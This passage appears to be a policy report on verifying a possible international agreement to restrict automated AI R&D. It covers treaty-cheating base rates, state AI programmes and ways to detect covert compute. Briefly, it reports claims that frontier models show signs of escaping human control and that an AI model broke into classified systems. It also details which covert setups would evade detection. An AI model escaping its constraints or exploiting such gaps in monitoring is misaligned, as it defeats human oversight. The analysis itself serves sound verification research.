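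Better inspection helps expose breaches. None of the eight states had an Additional Protocol in force at the time of its breach. These voluntary agreements give inspectors wider access and more information, and South Korea reported its experiments while making its first declaration under one. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) argues that exposing a cheat should count as a success for the treaty, though critics usually treat it as a failure. If that is right, a rise in known breaches may only reflect better inspection. The IAEA has stopped almost all of its inspections in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked the country in February 2026, so an absence of new findings there would be very weak evidence of compliance.

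Governments also sometimes keep quiet about breaches they find. American officials noticed Soviet "technical violations" of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground, but the two superpowers had a gentlemen's agreement not to criticise each other in public, as the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) documents.

Some leaders resisted temptation without leaving a record, which biases the rate the other way. Sweden is in the count because its preparations went far enough to leave extensive records. A prime minister who asked privately about a bomb, heard that it would cost too much and dropped the idea would probably not appear in any dataset. Leaving such states out of the denominator makes cheating look more common among tempted states than it is.

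These gaps could change the rate a lot. If outsiders have found only two-thirds of the breaches, and the undiscovered ones were also among the 23 states, the middle count rises from six to nine, or 39%. If outsiders found every breach, but another 20 states were seriously tempted and held back, the rate is six out of 43, or 14%. With both the missed breaches and the 20 extra states, it is nine out of 43, or 21%. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out exactly.

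States also watch each other, so these cases are not independent. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* finds that a record of few violations makes other members more likely to comply, while evidence of widespread cheating makes them more likely to cheat. A new AI agreement would start without such a record, and one early scandal could badly damage it.

### A defensible range

These figures suggest that a capable, strongly motivated state under a weakly verified rule has roughly a 15% to 40% chance of secretly breaking it at some point over several decades. The low end is based on the assumption that many states resisted temptation unnoticed, and the high end on the assumption that a fair number of breaches are still hidden. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is far more valuable than a bomb could reasonably give a higher estimate.

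Spread evenly over 30 years, the range is about 0.5% to 1.7% a year. But states do not cheat at an even pace. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its germ weapons programme in the first few years after signing the convention, and the test moratorium collapsed during a crisis. A two-year AI pause in the middle of a close race could therefore carry much of the risk that a weapons treaty carries over decades.

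Nobody can make a comparable count for companies. A treaty has one text and a public list of members, whereas AI companies' safety policies all differ, and no body like the IAEA's board rules on whether a company has kept its own. Regulators mostly investigate companies they already suspect, so a list of corporate scandals can't be turned into a breach rate. The AI companies' policies are also too new and too few for their record to prove much. Even if seven companies had each kept every promise so far, and someone had verified it, that would be weak evidence, because a true breach rate of 35% would still produce seven clean records about one time in 20.

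## What is publicly known of state AI programmes

A government would need either its own laboratory or a willing company to break an AI agreement in secret. No government is publicly known to build frontier models, the most capable of their time, by itself. Governments instead buy companies' models, adapt them for secret work, test them before release and help pay for the chips used for them. Neither the United States nor China has promised not to use AI to build AI, so a classified programme to do so in either country would not currently breach an agreement.

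### The United States

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that this was the commission's top recommendation. The commission wanted the government to give leading AI and data-centre companies long contracts, so even this plan relied more on companies than on a new state laboratory. The commission did not mention AI R&D automation in the recommendation, though any serious race to AGI would now use it. Congress has not publicly funded such a programme.

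The Genesis Mission is the closest the US government has publicly come to building its own advanced models. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and national laboratories into one AI platform. TechInformed describes a closed loop that would train scientific models and run robotic laboratories. For example, a model might propose a new alloy, a robot would make and test it, and the result would help train the next version. This resembles recursive self-improvement, except that the model would improve at metallurgy rather than at AI research.

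According to NEI Magazine, the order requires the mission to consider fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but not AI research itself. Better chips would speed up AI only indirectly. The mission is also public, since the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced in February that companies and universities would take part. However, the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission* describes the platform as secure, and outsiders might not notice if officials also used it for AI research.

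American agencies already use companies' models on classified systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that, according to the head of the NSA, Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of those systems within hours (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). That month, Ferreira covered a report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, 2026). Goldstein presumes that the targets of these operations were China and Iran (*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

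None of this reported work automates AI R&D. Six engineers could adapt a model for the NSA but could not train a frontier model from scratch. Still, a model that can find flaws in software can also write training code. An agency running a copy on its own closed network could use it to improve other models, and the public would have no way of finding out.

The government's testing framework also concerns hacking. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough for the framework to cover. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order does not mention AI R&D automation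 or authorise a compulsory licence for developing models.

Leading companies agreed to a detailed version in August, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term.

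During the review, a company's employees would reportedly have limited access to the model, so they could not freely use it to automate R&D on its successor. But officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, and by then the company's researchers may have been using the model for months. The framework would interrupt that use but reveal little about what it had already produced.

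### China

China's government supports AI on a very large scale, but the visible effort consists of companies competing under state direction rather than one national laboratory. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged a nationwide mobilisation for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the approach "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism", meaning that the state steers through infrastructure while many developers compete. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls the competition brutal.

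Beijing has an official interest in AGI. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a public plan to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The phrase comes at the end of a list that includes robots and groups of cooperating AI systems. The wording is much weaker than the American commission's language about racing, but a government with a secret project would be unlikely to announce it in a public plan.

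Chinese companies discuss self-improvement more openly. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls RSI a critical pathway to AGI and also warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a roadmap towards AI that improves without human intervention, described in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (CNA, 2026). As in the United States, evidence that a company is pursuing RSI is not evidence of a secret state programme.

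The best candidate for a government-backed route to AGI may be in Wuhan. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, describes projects there that expose AI to real work across the city, in the hope that AGI will emerge. The developers expect a "self-improving cycle" in which systems learn from being used. This differs from AI agents doing the research for the next model.

China's limited access to advanced chips makes a central state project harder. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites Chinese practitioners who said Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese developers therefore still train frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad. A secret state project could use those partners and risk exposure, or use Chinese chips and accept slower progress. It could also take scarce foreign chips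 from Chinese companies, but that would weaken the firms China's AI strategy depends on.

The laboratories' leaders also told the Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to stop publishing their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. But press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Such restrictions would be weak evidence that the state was taking more control of frontier research, since a government might also impose them for commercial reasons.

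Specialists disagree about how seriously China takes AGI. Interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes Xi as seeing AI mainly as a way to improve many other industries. A leadership with that view would have little reason to bet on a central AGI project. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and RSI than most people believe, and calls himself an outlier.

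Sheehan and Chorzempa may both be right, because Sheehan describes the leadership and Chorzempa describes companies. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, recommends asking what someone means by "AGI", and whom they mean by "China", before asking how committed China is to building it. Qian also finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come from contact with the physical world, whereas Americans expect it to come from software rapidly improving itself. An American analyst looking only for a giant data centre full of AI researchers could miss an effort built around robots and factories.

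### Chinese warnings about losing control

Chinese officials have discussed the loss of control over AI for some time. In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that the country had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. Beijing has since warned in a safety framework that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

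*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, under the byline Qing Yuan (青原). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

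The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on faked recordings, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The essay calls for keeping AI under human control and setting red lines, but it does not name any capability that developers must not build or propose slowing development. It suggests that countries first build trust through less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also blames "individual countries" for damaging trust with export controls, a clear reference to the United States.

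Warnings like this can serve more than one purpose. In July, 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the journal's website, used a break-in by OpenAI's agents as evidence against America's market-led approach. Some readers take the November essay as the journal's own view, not a change in policy. The essay is reasonable evidence that people close to the leadership take loss of control seriously, which would make a reckless race less attractive to them, but it is much weaker evidence about what military or intelligence laboratories are doing.

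A more formal commitment may follow. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Until the two governments publish a text, nobody can say whether the guardrails would cover AI built by AI, or what would count as breaking them.

### Other states

A few smaller states have built language models through public institutions. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body, has released its Falcon models since 2023. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. These projects show that a government can organise its own training runs. However, the models have not led the field, and their developers published them.

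### How a company's work could become secret

Under a 2009 executive order, American officials can classify a company's research only if the government owns it, controls it or commissioned it. The law treats much information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret no matter who creates it, but no equivalent rule covers AI.

The easiest way for a government to set up a secret AI programme is by contract. An agency could pay a company to have employees with security clearances improve a model on a closed network. Their results would then be government information that officials could classify, even if colleagues at the same company were doing similar work openly. This would require no emergency or new law, and a willing company would have no reason to challenge it in court.

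Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can also withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if publication would harm national security. Several thousand of these secrecy orders are in force. In 1978 officials imposed one on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after public protest. The orders work through patent applications, and AI companies usually keep their most valuable training methods secret instead of patenting them, so the orders would miss much of the work.

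The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the government might use the act to take so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would be almost like nationalisation, though the companies would remain privately owned. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a literal reading of the act appears to allow this use, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

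Outright nationalisation would be the hardest route to take and to hide. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it without Congress. A partial stake would be easier. 周力's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) ("From technological change to global governance"), a Chinese commentary, claims that the US Treasury secretary has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. Even if this is accurate, a 5% stake would not by itself let the government control a company or classify its research.

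The US government can also put heavy pressure on a company without classifying anything. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer to comply. A company that has been through this may find it hard to refuse a secret government contract.

The Chinese state faces fewer obstacles to using companies for secret work. A 2017 law requires organisations to support national intelligence work and protect any secrets they learn from it, and a company has little chance of defeating a demand for such support in court. Beijing could therefore bring part of a company into a classified programme without owning the company or announcing any change.

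### Would a government project be more careful?

Security is the strongest argument for putting frontier AI under one government project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may not be able to protect their models from determined foreign states without government help.

A single project would also end the race between American companies. If the nearest Chinese developer were six months behind, the project could in principle spend most of that time on safety without losing its lead. A company that paused for six months on its own would expect its American competitors to overtake it.

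Centralising the work would not make anyone use the time this way. The commission described its proposed programme as a race, so the programme's managers would have reason to keep the whole lead. Rivals abroad might respond with projects of their own. Secrecy would also keep out many independent critics, and a few officials would gain enormous power.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes safeguards in case a government does. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and employees would have a protected way to challenge decisions. The project would have to report to its leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability.

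The proposal addresses AI R&D automation directly. The board would limit what AI systems could do by themselves, and oversight would increase as research accelerated. This is stricter than current company policies in that the people racing to build the model would not have the final say on whether to continue.

Whether a government would be more careful than today's competing companies therefore depends mostly on who can stop the project. A government that gave an independent board that power and was willing to give up its lead for safety could be more careful. A classified race with no such board would probably be less careful, because it would face the same pressure to hurry with much less outside criticism. The secrecy around the NSA's warrantless surveillance suggests that officials who feel under threat may choose secrecy without independent oversight.

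Critics of the testing framework have a similar concern about oversight. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to govern frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency might still hold classified information, but it would have less interest in using the models for spying or attack.

### Findings for each country

The United States is publicly known to have a programme of AI for science, to use companies' models in classified work, and to have a testing framework that the public cannot read. As published or reported, none of these involves automating AI R&D. It is reasonable to infer that agencies adapt companies' models with secret data, because general models would otherwise be much less useful to them. Nobody without classified access could know whether an agency also uses those models to build better ones, or whether a company already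 does so under a classified contract.

The public record shows that the Chinese state supports AI, that Chinese companies work openly on self-improvement, and that officials have warned about losing control. China appears to have no central AGI project, judging by its leaders' stated priorities, the competition between its companies and its shortage of advanced chips. This inference is plausible, but it does little to rule out a smaller effort inside a military laboratory or a cooperative company. Outsiders cannot know what officials ask of companies in private, or whether the leadership's view of AGI has changed since its last public statement.

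## Physical traces of a secret programme

Secrecy laws and closed networks can keep people from learning about an AI programme, but the programme still needs chips, which use electricity and give off heat. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification. Verification here means methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. Monitoring computing power works only if the forbidden activity needs a noticeable amount of hardware, and some AI research needs very little.

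### What self-improvement consumes

Researchers can develop a new AI method on a single server. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, about the same as a powerful electric shower. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

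Testing whether an idea works in a large model takes far more compute. Scher notes that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in bigger ones, and that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. A programme that never ran large tests would have to guess which of its ideas to keep. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows research overall. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, rests partly on a guess that a tenth of the compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

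AI agents that do research also use compute themselves. Each agent in Anthropic's April safety research experiment used about $22 of compute per hour of work. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that is equivalent to about 11 chips per agent, so 10,000 agents working at once would need about 110,000 chips. The true number could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model and the task.

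A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 12,500 eight-chip servers, rated at about 130 MW in total before cooling. That is as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes use, based on the average of about 1.2 kW per household given in Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. It is still modest for the AI industry. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking gave xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating, 946 MW of computing power, about seven times as much. An all-out national effort could be even bigger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a cluster of 7.4 GW, nearly eight times the size of Colossus 2.

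A secret programme would also face a trade-off between speed and visibility, because a shorter programme gives outsiders less time to discover it but needs more chips running at once. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, two of which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. Parshall estimates that about 20,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in two years, using 32 MW including cooling. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would need about five months.

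| H100s | Rated server power | Typical use | Prospects for detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kW | Developing many new methods | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Medium-sized tests | Poor |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Large tests | Fairly good unless someone hides the site |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large training runs or thousands of AI researchers | Good, but not certain |

### Satellite and infrared images

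Analysts find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small looks unusual from above. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and everything needed for 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

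Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on one open study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find, since intelligence agencies may have better methods. The study also doesn't cover deliberate hiding. They think outsiders could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a determined state were hiding it, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

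Epoch AI, a civilian research group, estimates that its public database covered 46% of deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database combines satellite images with building permits and company documents. Most of the remaining capacity is missing because the researchers concentrate on large sites and generally leave out those that opened before 2024, not because it is secret. A building's absence from the database is therefore no reason for suspicion. The 46% figure is also a poor guide to how well the same methods would detect a secret site, which might have no public permits or press releases.

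Infrared images can help show whether a known building is in use, since nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, expects them to become a reference for tracking data-centre growth, though SatVu is describing its own product. Heat also doesn't show what the chips are calculating, so an AI data centre could be hard to tell from a cryptocurrency mine, which also runs rows of chips day and night.

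### Electricity records

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW around the clock. A utility would certainly notice this load but might not find it strange. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals among the customers with similar demand. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 MW. A large, steady load is therefore a reason to visit a site, but not proof of a secret programme.

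Parshall is more optimistic about finding small sites, at least in a country where inspectors trust the electricity data. Sixteen H100s with cooling use about 26 kW, the same as 20 homes, so they would stand out on a household meter. They would also look unusual on many business meters because most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had demand as steady as Parshall would expect from an AI site.

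Utilities already use electricity data to look for hidden activity. BC Hydro in Canada compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut electricity theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by more than 80%. The utility in Sacramento, California, gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average, to help them find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, sued over the Sacramento searches, which suggests that people might also object to a nationwide search for AI chips.

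Meter data alone would not reveal a small AI site that shared a meter with a much larger business. Parshall therefore calculates how many random inspections would find at least one site in a secret network. If there are N places to check, k of them contain secret chips and inspectors make n visits, then roughly:

chance of missing every site = (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 131 secret sites were hidden among 235,000 candidate places, inspectors making 5,300 visits over two years would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is around 2,650 visits a year, compared with about 30,000 by the American workplace-safety agency. A network of 131 sites could train a model with 10²⁶ calculations in two years. A training run a tenth that size would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one.

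These figures are about the closest thing in the literature to a published probability of detecting a covert data centre, but they depend on favourable assumptions. They assume that each visit finds the chips if they are there, that the chips draw power from the public grid and, most importantly, that inspectors can trust the meters. Trusting the meters is reasonable when a government is enforcing its own law against a company, but a government breaking a treaty would have control over its own utilities, so a rival would be unwise to rely on their records.

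### Counting chips

Inspectors could also look for missing chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret buildings, partly because developers may be able to spread one training run over many sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) also recommends tracking chips, along with forensic accounting and rewards or protection for whistleblowers.

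Chip tracking is practical because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agreement could require these companies to report every chip from the factory to its final location. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working even if dangerous AI comes to need much less compute, though they expect that finding hidden buildings would then soon become impossible.

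Chips that companies have already sold make a secret programme harder to detect. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many others, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but there is no reason to think that one actor has them all. Many probably belong to small cloud companies that have not broken any commitments.

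Chip smuggling shows how much computing power inspectors can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the central estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled compute left no public evidence. Smuggling chips breaks American export law, but the buyer may only want to run an ordinary chatbot, so smuggled chips are not in themselves a sign of secret AI research.

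Supplier records can provide more detail about individual cases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy only a few hundred chips at $30,000 each. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Opaque ownership is a good reason for sellers to ask questions, but many legitimate companies have it too. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, publishes a list of warning signs to help sellers decide when to ask.

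Investigators often find large diversions late. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a processor's circuits. TSMC made the dies, so having one dominant manufacturer in the supply chain did not prevent the sale.

Government purchases also leave records. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examines Chinese military tenders for systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. Such tenders are good evidence that a military uses commercial AI, but they provide little evidence about whether it is building better AI, and a military would probably not advertise its most secret purchases.

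The AI Futures Project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before a deal and does so competently, and that the United States enforces the deal well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the same result as tracking down 98.5% of existing chips.

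That share amounts to a large number of chips. The central estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, because the scenario expects there to be far more chips by the time of the deal. In a single place they would need about 1.9 GW at the H100's rating, twice as much as Colossus 2. The estimate doesn't include the chance that someone would find them later. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a secret project with this share would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But the scenario also restricts improvements in AI methods, and without that restriction they would help the secret project too. The forecasters disagreed about covert projects and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

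### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors could start counting chips in known data centres without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart propose regular visits and security cameras to make sure that chips do not leave. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests looking for undeclared chips in a declared building by checking the building against its design and using cameras in areas that should contain no chips.

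Counts would often disagree for innocent reasons. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would need about 6,250 repairs a year, or 17 a day, so technicians would constantly be removing and replacing parts. Inspectors would need good repair records to distinguish a faulty server from a missing one. Even a perfect count would not show how the chips were being used, since the same chips can serve customers or run experiments that a treaty forbids.

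### Where the secret work takes place

The value of physical detection depends heavily on where the secret work is done. Suppose an agreement bans research to make AI more capable, and someone breaks it in one of three places.

| Setting | Images and electricity records | Chip counts | Checks on how chips are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate hidden site | Very useful for large sites, weak for small ones | Useful if the records of sales are good | No help until someone finds the site |
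| A government enclave in a known data centre | Show the building but not who uses it | Useful if inspectors can enter | Useful if the government allows them |
| A company's declared machines | Almost no help | No help, because every chip is where it should be | The only technical check that would work |

A hidden site gives outsiders the most chances to detect a secret programme, because its owner needs land, power, cooling and chips, and each can leave independent evidence. A large undeclared AI data centre would need explaining even before outsiders learned what it did. The most ambitious government programmes would also be detectable, because nobody could build a 7.4 GW cluster unnoticed.

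An enclave's building and power supply already have an innocent explanation. One thousand H100s would make up about 0.1% of the computing power at a site the size of Colossus 2. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, sometimes under secret arrangements, so an unnamed tenant is normal.

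Inspectors could ask to see the enclave, and an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But a government might keep legal military secrets in the same room. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.

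Forbidden work on declared machines may leave no physical trace. A company that broke the waiting period Amodei proposes for new models could use the same chips, building and amount of electricity as if it had complied, with the only difference being what its agents were working on.

### Checks on how chips are used

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Three are technical. Security features inside a chip could record its work. Devices attached to the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, to be compared with what the company says it ran. Sensors could measure things like power use, while inspectors reran a sample of the declared work on trusted computers to check whether the results matched. The other three layers are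 whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

The technical layers would support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how the company used nearly all of those hours, too few remain for a large forbidden training run.

Compute accounting is much less effective at detecting small experiments. If inspectors confirmed 99% of the company's chip-hours, the other 1% would equal 1,000 chips running all month. At 40% of an H100's rated speed, those chips could run about 1,000 experiments of 10²¹ calculations each, roughly the compute used to develop the typical innovation in Barnett's analysis. A rule against large training runs is therefore easier to verify than a rule against research.

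Automated research would also be harder to detect or limit than training. Parshall and an earlier study by Kimpson and colleagues found that training a model and running a finished one produce different patterns of power use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitoring these patterns would work against a state trying to defeat it. Even if it did, it would not distinguish an AI agent doing research from a chatbot answering a customer, because both are finished models producing text. The limits on data links that Scher and Thiergart favour have the same weakness. Slow connections between groups of chips would hamper a large training run but still let the chips produce text, including research.

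Inspectors would have to examine the content of the work to catch that kind of breach. Scher's list of 28 possible mechanisms includes AI systems that read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Other mechanisms would monitor what models write for signs of forbidden research, or allow chips to run only approved models. Inspectors would need to know that the review covered everything and that nobody had tampered with the reviewing AI. They would still have to sort research by its purpose, which no sensor can do.

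Most of these checks are not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of development, though they thought one device for monitoring existing chips could be designed and tested in under two years. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten still put the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also list basic items that still need building, such as small computing clusters that rival countries both trust. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends test facilities, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre.

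These are engineering problems, and specialists mostly expect them to be solvable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable approaches for many kinds of agreement and argues that research now would make verifying later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. But an agreement signed this winter would have to rely on satellite images, sales records, visits to known sites and the people who work there.

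## People as a source of leaks and testimony

Satellites photographed Soviet biological weapons sites for years, but analysts could not tell from the images what happened inside, because a plant that grows germs for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, the institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, could explain what the work was for. Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992, could explain more because he had been second in command at Biopreparat and knew how its sites were connected.

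Sensors cannot record purpose, but the engineer who instructs a company's AI agents knows whether they are serving customers or doing forbidden research.

People can also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories, and the United States used the story to argue for invading in 2003. Nobody found the laboratories, and he later admitted inventing them. Testimony is most valuable when the witness tells inspectors where to look, for example by naming a building or the shell company that bought the chips.

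### When scientists fall silent

Outsiders can sometimes detect a secret programme because its researchers stop publishing. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on nuclear fission. He found no response. American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, and the leading researchers in the field no longer appeared in them. Flyorov inferred from the journals alone that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April. Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project by then.

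The silence on fission was informative because physicists had published freely on it until 1940. Leading AI companies stopped publishing freely years ago, and it is now normal for them not to publish how they train large models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety.

A change in someone's usual behaviour would be more informative. A researcher might stop publishing, posting and attending conferences without announcing a new job. A company that had regularly reported how much of its research was done by AI might stop doing so, or a Chinese laboratory that had always released its models and methods might stop releasing them. All of these have innocent explanations, such as a new start-up, a cautious lawyer or an export rule, so they would justify asking questions but not much more. A careful cheater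 would also keep publishing harmless work, so there might be no change to notice.

A ban on some kinds of AI research would make a lack of publications even harder to interpret, because honest researchers would also stop publishing on those subjects. Inspectors could still read what is published, as the IAEA does with nuclear science, but they would learn more by finding out where the researchers had gone. For example, if 40 specialists left their jobs after a ban and only 20 turned up in new ones, inspectors would want to find the other 20.

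### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He built it to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Each of the N people involved has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in a given year, whether by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Treating this as a constant yearly rate gives the chance of exposure by year t:

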